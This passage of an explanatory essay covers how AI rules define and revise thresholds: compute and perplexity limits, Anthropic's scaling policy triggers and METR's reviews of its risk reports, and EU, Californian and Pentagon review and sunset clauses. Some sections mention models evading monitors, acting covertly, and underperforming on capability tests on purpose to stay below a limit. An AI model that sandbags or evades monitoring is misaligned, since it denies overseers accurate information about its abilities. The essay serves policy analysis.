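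Defenders of compute thresholds can concede all this and reply that the number is only needed to select models for closer examination. A developer can estimate compute before training begins, whereas tests of dangerous abilities can't be run until the model exists. Regulators can use a threshold of 10²⁵ operations without believing that this much compute makes a model dangerous, just as a tax authority can ask banks to report large cash deposits without believing that every one is criminal.

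This is a good answer to the objection that thresholds cover harmless models, provided the examination puts little burden on developers. Current duties are fairly light. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on requiring developers to implement and publish safety frameworks, which most large companies can manage. More drastic measures need evidence about the particular model. The think tank FAI's analysis of the July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act describes a power to suspend a model's development or deployment, and a count of operations would be a weak reason for using it.

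The reply doesn't work for dangerous models below the threshold, because they never get the closer examination. A legislature can reduce that risk by setting the number low and by letting a regulator designate other models, as the EU does. Designation requires some of the judgment that the number was meant to avoid, but only for the few models that someone has reason to suspect.

### OpenAI's proposal to use perplexity

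In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a measure that would take better algorithms into account. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, suggested that AI companies agree on "common limits" based partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's chief executive and president, backed the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*.

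As it reads, a model gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). If it gives the token that actually comes next a probability of one quarter every time, its perplexity is 4. If it gives one half, its perplexity is 2. Over a text of *N* tokens, with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ for the tokens that actually appear, the formula is:

perplexity = exp(−(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *N*)

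Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, which they call the loss; lower is better. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a passage in which Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" when the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.7. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, that is a perplexity of about 2.

Under the proposal, companies would promise not to cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reached a stated milestone, such as a successor to current methods of checking a model's written reasoning. Altman and Brockman would let the limits loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company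 that broke it.

Perplexity has an advantage over compute. If a developer finds a method that trains an equally good text predictor with a tenth of the operations, the compute count falls by 90% but the perplexity stays the same. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes someone at METR who calls perplexity "directionally much better than just compute" for this reason.

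But perplexity doesn't measure what a model learns after pretraining. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published the company's own loss figures and welcomed the exchange of data. He called loss "an excellent research tool" but identified three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. His best evidence came from OpenAI's models, which he scored on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that combines results from many tests. Faisal reports these figures.

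| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. Three Claude models with nearly the same loss had scores ranging from 130 to 140. Kaplan concludes that a model's loss indicates the least it can do, but not the most. Mowshowitz similarly reads OpenAI's figures as showing little improvement in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. A perplexity limit would therefore have reflected very little of OpenAI's progress in that period.

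In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a cap. He studied reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. Among those with the same perplexity, capability scores rose about half as fast as among the leading ones. If the same held for closed models from companies such as OpenAI, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure it would hold, particularly if a cap made companies put all their effort into later training.

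Kaplan also worries that a company at the cap could pretrain a smaller model and rely more heavily on reinforcement learning, which might be less safe. The threshold would stay in place but push developers towards methods it doesn't measure.

Comparing models from different companies is harder still. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. Two models might predict the same page equally well, with a total loss of 130, but one divides it into 130 tokens and the other into 200. Their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.65, so a lower limit of 0.7 would stop only the second. Companies could fix this by dividing the total loss by the number of characters and testing every model on the same text. They would then have to keep that text out of every model's training data.

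Perplexity is also an odd measure for what Altman and Brockman want to limit, which is "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". Language models have been better than people at predicting the next token for years, including models that could not book a flight. Pachocki also asked for "other measurements", and how well the limits would work depends largely on what those are.

Kaplan would replace a single cap with three measures: a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether a model can evade the systems that monitor it, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Auditors based inside the companies would check the results. These measures are closer to what people fear than perplexity or compute, but they come later, after a company has paid for a training run and has a reason to use what it made. A capability score can also stop being informative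 when models answer nearly every question correctly, and a model could stay below the limit by performing badly on purpose.

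## Did companies' capability triggers work when models reached them?

Kaplan's proposal to judge models by tests of what they can do, rather than by perplexity alone, builds on something AI companies already attempt. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary promises about what it would do once its models gained certain dangerous abilities. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI. The capability triggers in these frameworks are usually called "capability thresholds".

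A limit-based definition fails when a model gains a new ability, which is when a capability trigger should take effect. Anthropic's policy is the best test of whether that happens, because the company has revised it eight times and its models have come close to several of the policy's thresholds.

### From a named ability to a pause

Under a capability trigger, a company names an ability and tests each new model for it. If a model has the ability, or the company can't rule it out, the company adds safeguards. If the safeguards aren't ready, it stops training or releasing such models until they are.

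Suppose a company names the ability to break into a water utility's control system as a capability trigger. Its engineers build a copy of the system and let a new model attack it twenty times. If the model gets in, the company must restrict who can use it and prevent theft of its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. If the model fails every time, the engineers can't be sure it lacks the ability. A model that succeeds in one attempt in ten has a 12% chance of failing all twenty, and a skilled hacker might get more out of the model than the engineers did.

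The third step therefore has to cover cases where a company can't tell whether a model has reached a threshold, as well as cases where it has shown that the model has. In the second version of its policy, Anthropic promised to "act as though the model has surpassed" a threshold if it could not show that the model was safely below it.

### What Anthropic promised in 2023 and 2024

Anthropic (2023) based its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) loosely on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. It described ASL-2 as the "current system", meaning models such as Claude 2, which showed early signs of dangerous abilities but were too unreliable to add much risk. ASL-3 covered models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and survive without human help. Anthropic defined these signs of autonomy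 as a "50% aggregate success rate" on a list of tasks.

In its first policy, Anthropic left ASL-4 undefined, explaining that any attempt to define all the future levels at once would "almost certainly not stand the test of time". It promised to define the tests for ASL-4 before it trained an ASL-3 model. The policy was therefore partly limit-based, but Anthropic had set a deadline for replacing each description.

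Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) separated the abilities that trigger safeguards from the safeguards themselves. The weapons threshold was the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A new threshold covered AI that could do AI research, which might speed up progress so much that no one could assess the risks in time. Anthropic has rewritten this threshold more than any other.

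| Version | Threshold for automating AI research |
|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | None |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Do all the work of an "entry-level remote-only Researcher" at the company; alternatively, bring about "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling" |
| 2.1, March 2025 | The same two abilities, as separate thresholds |
| 3.0, February 2026 | "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" |
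| 3.4, July 2026 | Replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or double the pace of AI progress, plausibly in large part through automation |

In version 2.0, Anthropic also stopped treating self-replication as a trigger, because it had concluded that the ability, at the level it first described, did not require ASL-3 safeguards. It no longer fixed its tests in advance, because tests set that way might miss new dangers or raise false alarms. Instead, staff had to argue in writing that a model was far enough below each threshold, and the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" decided whether the argument was good enough.

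Anthropic's policy page lists some small lapses from the policy's first year. Anthropic finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. Staff replaced the autonomy tasks that the policy specified, and some tests left out standard techniques for getting the best performance from a model. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk, and it extended the deadline to six months.

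### The weapons threshold brought in safeguards

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 protections. It applied them because it could no longer rule out, as it had for earlier models, that the model could help someone with a science degree make a weapon. It had not established that the model could do this. The protections included classifiers, which are programs that screen conversations and block help with weapons, and tighter security for the model's weights.

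The strongest evidence that capability triggers can work is that Anthropic followed a rule it had written earlier and adopted expensive safeguards before anyone had shown that the model was dangerous.

Anthropic had also changed its requirements shortly before the release. In March 2025 it dropped its promise to define the next level's tests before building models at the current one, and promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. On 14 May, eight days before the release, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the main weapons danger came from large numbers of people getting unguarded access to a model, and that few employees could steal one. The argument is reasonable, but people are likely to doubt that it was the real reason, because Anthropic relaxed the standard about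 a week before having to meet it.

The safeguards also had a gap that Anthropic didn't notice for eleven months. Between May 2025 and April 2026, the classifiers did not cover conversations by the company's contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic fixed the problem and found no evidence of misuse, but acknowledged that similar gaps might exist elsewhere, according to a summary on the investment site Webull. The trigger had worked, but Anthropic then failed to connect the filter to every place where people used the model.

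Anthropic has since reworded its higher weapons threshold, which concerns new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Under the February 2026 wording, a model reached the threshold if it could "significantly help" groups such as expert teams with moderate resources to cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Since May 2026, the model must be able to "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" such a project would otherwise need, but the damage need only be comparable to that of COVID-19. Anthropic now also uses a fixed baseline, asking whether a team with only the best AI models of 2023 would have needed a world-leading specialist. Without a fixed date, each new model would look less helpful because the previous one was already available.

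### The research threshold became a matter of judgment

Anthropic had planned to use an easier test to show that a model had not reached the company's research threshold. If a model could not complete a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours, it was clearly not ready to replace a researcher. That test stopped being useful once METR's time horizons for leading models reached that range.

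The system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the safety document that Anthropic published with the model in February 2026, reported that the model scored so highly on most of the automated tests for AI research that they no longer showed what it couldn't do. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. None thought that better tools could make the model able to replace an entry-level researcher within three months.

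The staff knew the job better than any outsider, but there were only sixteen of them, and as Anthropic employees they had a stake in the result. The threshold was also hard to judge because the job it referred to was changing. If AI takes over the routine coding that new researchers used to do, Anthropic will hire new researchers for whatever AI still does badly. A model could then keep improving without ever matching an "entry-level" researcher.

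On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that it had judged Opus 4.6 not to have crossed the threshold, but acknowledged that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Crossing the threshold would have required the company to explain how it had reduced the risk of models pursuing harmful goals of their own. Anthropic chose to publish a report on that risk anyway. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) was a trial of the format, done a few months earlier "as practice" for such a duty. It put the risk from the summer 2025 models at "very low, but not fully negligible".

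So the trigger partly worked, in that Anthropic did much of what the threshold required but did not concede that a model had reached it. Under a stricter reading of Anthropic's own rule, a company that can rule out an ability only by polling its staff has arguably failed to rule it out. Anthropic replaced the threshold two weeks later, so the question no longer applied.

### Why Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause

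Anthropic once described its promise to pause as "perhaps the most notable aspect" of its policy, in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies. In May 2025, the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still opened with "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, no longer contains that commitment.

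Anthropic's reason was that the danger to the world depends on every developer, so if it stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals, such as keeping its ASL-3 protections, from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It has moved protection against theft by the best-resourced states to the second category.

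This reversed Anthropic's 2023 position. The company had refused to measure its models against those of other companies, arguing that if rivals' models posed a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". But Williams and Freund show that the promise always had an exception. In the first version, it covered an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version extended it to any rival about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

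Once a model has crossed the research threshold, Anthropic will still delay development in two situations. In one, it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. In the other, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, and Anthropic has not yet matched them. The company admits that it will often lack the information to know whether either situation applies. In April 2026 it added that it remains free to pause in other cases.

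Anthropic replaced the old promise with a list of safety goals, which it calls ambitious but not binding, and a report every three to six months on the risks of its models. The reports also cover models that only its staff use, if these pose significantly greater risks than the models it has already assessed.

Williams and Freund at first thought that the change made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, because publishing a worrying report would cause less outcry than breaking a promise to pause. They also expected other companies to use the change as an excuse, and complained that Anthropic would be "grading its own homework". They came to see the change more favourably, partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause. They thought it better for the company to admit that it could not keep the promise than to leave it in place and use a footnote to get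 out of it.

They also report Anthropic's argument that if reaching a threshold means expensive safeguards or a halt, the company has a reason to conclude that no model has reached it. This weakness of capability triggers grows with how much the trigger requires. If a trigger requires only a report, the company can be expected to answer honestly, but its answer may change nothing, which is an equally serious weakness. Anthropic has in effect accepted less of the fourth step in the hope of getting more candour in the second.

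### What METR found in Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) shows some sign of that candour. In August 2026 it raised the company's estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment, meaning models that pursue goals their developers didn't intend, from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed the gap in the weapons classifiers.

The misalignment threshold describes models that people rely on heavily, that have access to sensitive systems, and that have a "moderate capacity for autonomous, goal-directed operation and subterfuge". Anthropic argued that the risk was low because its models were unlikely to be good at acting covertly and probably had no severe hidden misalignment. It also argued that, if they did, monitoring would probably stop much of the harm.

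METR examined this case in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

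If they are right, the claim that the risk is low is itself limit-based. It holds while models are bad at deceiving the people who watch them, and a more capable model could make it false even if Anthropic's practices stayed the same. Under its policy, the company allows the argument for safety to "rely heavily on capability limitations" at first, but expects it to need other support as the danger becomes harder to rule out.

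Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

METR had more access when it studied whether AI was speeding up AI research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* had already found that the February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion that this risk was very low. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests had saturated by August. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but called it "plausible that they had crossed their early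 warning threshold".

Readers can't check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. More access will not make this threshold simple to measure, because even people who saw that evidence could interpret much of it in several ways, and researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain.

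The uncertainty matters because Anthropic's policy requires a full outside review only if the company concludes that a model has crossed the research threshold and that its public report omits important information. METR's work came about through agreements with Anthropic. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company alongside its board, has also been able to demand a review, so executives no longer decide alone.

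### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind word their triggers

The table compares the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework with the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| First research threshold | "High": as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Use of the model has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past |
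| Higher research threshold | "Critical": a superhuman AI researcher, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for months | The model could fully automate any Google team that works on improving AI, at a similar cost |
| Who decides | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group; the board can overrule them | Internal governance bodies |
| Changes from earlier versions | Dropped persuasion as a tracked risk; allowed weaker safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable ones | Added a threshold for harmful manipulation; said more about models that resist human control |

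Neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind lets an outsider decide whether a model has reached a threshold. Like Anthropic, both have taken precautions without proof that a model had reached one. In July 2025 OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as "High" for biological risk without definitive evidence that it could help a novice cause severe harm. Google DeepMind sets alert levels below its thresholds, and in 2025 its Gemini 2.5 Pro model reached the alert level for cyberattacks.

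OpenAI's comparison with 2024 is a more stable standard than Anthropic's "entry-level researcher", because work at OpenAI in 2024 will not change as AI improves. But the comparison will become harder to make each year as people's memories of working without AI fade.

The two companies also disagree about persuasion. OpenAI removed it from the risks it tracks under the framework five months before Google DeepMind added a threshold for manipulation. Their models were broadly similar, so the disagreement is about which harms belong in such a policy, and a better test of the models would not settle it.

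### Can a company rewrite its own trigger?

Anthropic's chief executive and responsible scaling officer decide whether a model has reached a capability threshold, so the trigger isn't automatic. They also propose changes to the threshold, which the board approves after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Because the company writes, applies and amends the rule itself, the rule can't bind it in the way a law would.

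Anthropic can reply that fixed wording would have been a mistake. Its 2023 test for self-replication would have required ASL-3 safeguards for abilities that it later decided didn't need them, and models would by now have saturated a fixed list of tests.

Within weeks, the research threshold in version 3.0 also proved ambiguous. "Two years of progress in one" could mean that AI systems improve twice as fast, or that researchers get twice as much done. Anthropic chose the first meaning in April 2026. The two meanings differ greatly because doubling research effort does not necessarily double the results.

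By July another question had come up, about whether AI tools would cross the threshold if they doubled the rate of progress only by preventing a slowdown. Anthropic settled this in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Suppose better algorithms and more computing power together bring a ninefold gain each year. Doubling that rate would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in one year, as much as two ordinary years. If progress would have slowed to threefold a year without AI, but AI tools keep it at ninefold, the tools have also doubled the rate, since two years at threefold give ninefold. Anthropic would not count this second case as crossing the threshold, because progress is no faster than before.

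That answer fits the stated aim of catching the start of runaway self-improvement. It also means that AI could become responsible for half of a company's progress without setting off the trigger, if human research slowed at the same time. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

These examples show that someone must be able to change the wording, but not that the company should be free to choose when. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, one week before the cut-off date for the August risk report, and METR later thought that the models covered by that report might have crossed the threshold. The timing doesn't prove a bad motive, because people notice ambiguity in a definition when a case comes close to it. Honest revisions will therefore tend to happen at the same times as self-serving ones.

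Anthropic could tell the two apart by applying both the old and new wording to all its existing models and publishing both sets of results. If the results match, the revision made no difference for those models. If a model crosses the old threshold but not the new one, the company would have to explain why the old one was mistaken, and an outside reviewer could judge that explanation. A stricter rule would apply new wording only to models the company has not yet trained, unless the change makes the threshold easier to reach.

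Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy already requires part of this. Anthropic publishes a record of each change by the date it takes effect and keeps earlier versions online, so outsiders can see which words changed and how close its models were to the triggers at the time. But publicity restrains only a company that cares about its reputation. Anthropic also now meets its legal duties through a separate compliance document, so it can rewrite the policy without changing the text it prepared for regulators.

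## Do review dates and expiry dates keep definitions current?

Anthropic decides when to revise its policy, so a change made just before an assessment looks suspicious even if the company made it honestly. A legislature can avoid this problem by writing a date into a rule at the start. A review clause requires an authority to re-examine the rule on that date, while a sunset clause ends the rule then unless the legislature renews it.

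Review dates and expiry dates differ most when the legislature doesn't act. Suppose the hospital law in the first section had included a date three years ahead. Under a review clause, the health ministry recommends a new definition in its report because software now places orders by itself. If the legislature is too busy to respond, the old definition stays, and the most capable software remains exempt from logging and testing. Under a sunset clause, the whole law lapses if the legislature does nothing, so hospitals can stop testing the weaker programs too. The threat of a lapse is supposed to make legislators act, but the lapse itself doesn't correct the definition.

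### What the EU has to review, and when

The EU's AI Act has an unusually detailed review clause. Its text, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 112*, gives the Commission these main deadlines.

| Deadline | What the Commission must review |
|---|---|
| Every year | The list of high-risk uses and the list of banned practices |
| 2 August 2028, then every four years | The broad areas that contain the high-risk uses, the transparency duties, and supervision |
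| 2 August 2028 | Whether the AI Office has enough powers and resources |
| 2 August 2029, then every four years | The Act as a whole |
| 2 August 2031 | Enforcement |

The EU AI Act's definition of an AI system is first due for re-examination in the general review in 2029, five years after the Act entered into force. The definition is not among the items the Commission must review every year, but the Commission must propose amendments whenever they are necessary, taking account of developments in technology.

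Reviewing the list of high-risk uses more often makes some sense because the Commission can add to it by delegated act, whereas changing the definition or the list of bans takes a new law. The Commission can add a use if it falls within one of eight existing areas, such as employment, and is at least as risky as the uses already listed.

The Commission's delegated powers also have an expiry date, five years after the Act entered into force, but they renew automatically for another five years unless the European Parliament or the Council objects.

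### The first yearly review

The European Commission sent its first yearly review, *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), to the other institutions on 20 May 2026. It had gathered most of the evidence a year earlier. It consulted national governments in May and June 2025, received 547 responses to a public consultation that summer, and sorted 3,791 incidents from an OECD database that draws mainly on news coverage. The most recent incidents were from May 2025, a year before the report appeared.

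Most governments saw no need to change the list of banned practices or the list of high-risk uses, mainly because they had no experience of applying either. The duties for high-risk systems had not started, and national authorities could not yet enforce the bans. Legislators later postponed the duties for listed high-risk uses to December 2027, so governments will still lack experience of applying that list at the next yearly review.

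The public consultation also shows less satisfaction with the lists than the report suggests. Just over 10% of respondents proposed new bans, and about 20% wanted changes to the high-risk uses. The Commission counted everyone who left these questions blank as finding the lists sufficient.

The Commission did find one gap in its review. It concluded that the existing bans on manipulating people or exploiting their vulnerabilities did not cover systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent, because these systems don't manipulate the victims into doing anything. It marked other subjects for monitoring, including therapy chatbots, debt collection and software that screens tenants, but not AI agents.

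### Where the November 2025 amendments came from

The Commission had proposed amending the Act on 19 November 2025, six months before it published that review. The European Union gave other reasons for the proposal. Consultations had shown that national authorities and technical standards were not ready, and the Commission had promised to reduce burdens on business. The European Parliament's research service links the proposal to the Draghi report, which argued that excessive regulation made European companies less competitive.

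Companies and the US government had also been asking for changes. The industry association DIGITALEUROPE says in *AI omnibus* (2026) that it had led calls to simplify the Act since early 2025. The Irish Times' *EU set to water down landmark AI Act* (2025) reports that a senior EU official said the EU had been "engaging" with the Trump administration on adjustments. Reuters' *EU to delay 'high risk' AI rules until 2027* (2025) describes the wider package as an attempt to cut red tape, head off criticism from large technology companies and make Europe more competitive.

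The amendments therefore came from a political programme and outside pressure, and the review clause contributed little. The Commission did not carry out an impact assessment because it considered the changes "technical in nature", which some of those affected disputed. It estimated savings of up to €429.5 million a year, more than half of them from no longer requiring companies to ensure that their staff understood AI.

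An unscheduled revision can improve a definition, as it did when the OECD changed its own before a review was due. But a scheduled review has to follow a set method and cover certain questions, while the sponsors of an unscheduled revision choose which problems to fix.

The final law of July 2026 changed the definition of a "safety component". An AI system used as a safety component of a regulated product, such as a lift, can count as high-risk. The European Union was concerned that the old definition covered too much, so under the new one a component has a safety function only if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. A component whose failure would endanger people still counts. The law did not change the definition of an AI system.

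The yearly review may have had some influence on legislators' decision to add a ban on sexual deepfakes. The Commission had not proposed the ban in November, and the law's recitals mention the duty to keep the list of bans under review. But Parliament approved the final text on 16 June, less than four weeks after the report came out, so the report probably added support for a change that legislators were already negotiating.

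### California's yearly recommendations

California's SB 53 has a narrower review clause that covers its definitions. The state's Department of Technology must advise by 1 January 2027, and every year after, whether and how to change the law's definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, as Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025) explains. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* adds that the department must consider technological developments, international standards and the views of interested parties.

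The recommendations go to the state legislature, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The department cannot change the definitions itself, so the threshold will stay at 10²⁶ operations until legislators amend it. In the EU, the Commission can change the equivalent threshold by delegated act.

Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) presents the yearly review as a response to "scope creep", the risk that cheaper computing will bring more developers under a law meant for the leading companies. That risk would be a reason to raise the threshold, but some Claude models that advanced the state of the art fell below it, which suggests the law may already cover too little. The department's first recommendations will have to deal with both problems, which a single number can't solve.

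A yearly recommendation could be useful even if legislators ignore it, because it puts on public record that an official body considers a definition outdated. That makes inaction harder to excuse. SB 53 would be stronger if it also required the legislature to vote on each recommendation or explain why it had not.

### The Pentagon's expiry date

The US Defense Department's policy on autonomous weapons once had an expiry date. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), usually called Directive 3000.09, required that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A senior official had to review the guidance "as necessary" as technology advanced. This review had no set date, much like the monitoring of computers that CONTU advised in 1978. The department also had to reissue the directive, cancel it or certify it as current within five years.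 Otherwise, it would expire on 21 November 2022.

In May 2017 the Department of Defense published an amended version of the directive without the sentence that would have made it expire in November 2022. The department described the changes as "administrative" updates to titles and references. The directive therefore remained in force after November 2022, and its replacement, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect two months later.

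A deadline still seems to have caused the replacement, because the department generally limits how long its directives can go without renewal. The Department of Defense's *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'* lists that requirement among the reasons for the update, along with changes in the department and the world. Breaking Defense quotes Michael Horowitz, the official who briefed reporters, as saying that the release was "driven by the timelines of DoD bureaucracy", which required the department to reissue, update or cancel a directive every ten years.

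The deadline had little effect on the definitions. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) found that the new text kept the 2012 definition of an autonomous weapon system, which covers weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The new glossary shortened "human operator" to "operator", but it defined an operator as a person, so the meaning stayed the same. Horowitz called the changes "relatively minor clarifications and refinements", but Scharre, in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023), described this as the first major update since 2012.

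Keeping the definition was reasonable because it describes what a weapon does, so a weapon that becomes better at choosing targets is still covered. The British definition, which required a machine to understand "higher-level intent", needed a deadline much more but had none. But a reissue doesn't prove that anyone has re-examined the text. The judiciary in England and Wales reissued its AI guidance twice without changing its sentence about chatbots' reasoning.

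President Trump ordered the next revision before another ten years had passed. His memorandum on AI in national security, signed on 5 June 2026, requires the Pentagon to update the directive, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* puts the 90-day deadline for the update in early September. The memorandum also directs the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster.

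Senator Ruben Gallego objected to the speed in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Gallego (2026) warned of the risks to American troops and allies, and asked how the Pentagon would reduce them if the new version shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgment. A ten-year cycle gives officials no particular reason to loosen or tighten a rule, but a president who orders a revision usually wants a particular result, and a short deadline leaves critics less time to oppose it.

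### When an exemption expires

The EU's rules on scanning private messages show what can happen when a sunset clause takes effect. A 2002 directive protects the confidentiality of "electronic communications services", which at first meant mainly telephone and internet companies. From 21 December 2020, the EU applied a wider definition that included messaging apps and webmail, so that a message would have the same protection as a phone call.

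Facebook and other companies had been voluntarily scanning messages for known images of child sexual abuse, and under the new definition this could be an unlawful breach of confidentiality. The EU wrote a temporary exemption, but it did not take effect until August 2021, and Facebook stopped scanning messages in the EU in the meantime. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, an American organisation that collects reports of such material, said that EU-related reports fell by 58% in the first months.

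The exemption was due to expire in August 2024, and legislators hoped to have a permanent law by then. They could not agree on one, largely because they disagreed over whether authorities should be able to compel companies to scan messages, including encrypted ones, so they extended the exemption to 3 April 2026. In March 2026 Parliament and the Council failed to agree on a second extension, and the exemption lapsed.

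The expiry date forced legislators to return to the subject twice, but it did not make them settle it. It also favoured opponents of scanning, who could end the practice by withholding their agreement. With a permanent exemption, they would have needed a majority to repeal it.

Who gains when a provision expires depends on what the law would be without it. When this exemption lapsed, a restriction on companies returned. If a law on AI safety lapsed, its restrictions on companies would end, so a company that disliked the law would only have to delay its renewal. A sunset clause is therefore riskier in a law that protects the public from a well-organised industry than in an exemption like this one.

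### What research says about sunset clauses

The most systematic legal study is *Constitutional Sunsets and Experimental Legislation* (2014) by Sofia Ranchordás, a law professor. She argues that temporary laws don't make the law too uncertain, because people can plan around an expiry date they know in advance. Outdated permanent laws also create uncertainty, she argues, because nobody knows how officials will apply them. But she thinks legislatures should say at the start what a temporary law is for and how they will evaluate it.

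Ranchordás also recommends experimental legislation, in which a rule applies for a limited time to a limited group or area so that the legislature can compare the results. To test the hospital law, half of a country's regions could keep the old definition of AI for two years while the others used one that included software able to place orders. The ministry could then count how many dangerous errors the wider definition caught and how many harmless programs it brought in. The AI Act provides for regulatory sandboxes, where companies develop and test systems under official supervision, and the European Commission expects these to help it find gaps in the law. A sandbox is a weaker experiment because it usually has no comparison group and companies choose whether to take part.

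Much of the evidence on sunset clauses comes from the United States. Between 1976 and 1981, 36 states passed laws under which government agencies would close on a set date unless the legislature renewed them. When the political scientist Richard Kearney surveyed the results in 1990, about a dozen states had repealed their laws or stopped using them. The reviews took a lot of legislators' time, and most agencies survived.

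Congress also tends to renew federal laws that are due to expire. The Patriot Act of 2001 had 16 surveillance provisions that were due to expire at the end of 2005, and Congress made 14 of them permanent in 2006. Congress introduced a temporary tax credit for research in 1981 and extended it 16 times before making it permanent in 2015.

Sunset clauses may be useful even when most laws are renewed, because legislators may have renewed good laws or improved them in the process. In *Temporary Legislation* (2007), the law professor Jacob Gersen argues that an expiry date lets a legislature act early, while it knows little, and decide again with better information. This could answer the Collingridge dilemma if somebody collects the information in the meantime. The yearly review of the AI Act had little information to use because the Act's main rules had not started to apply.

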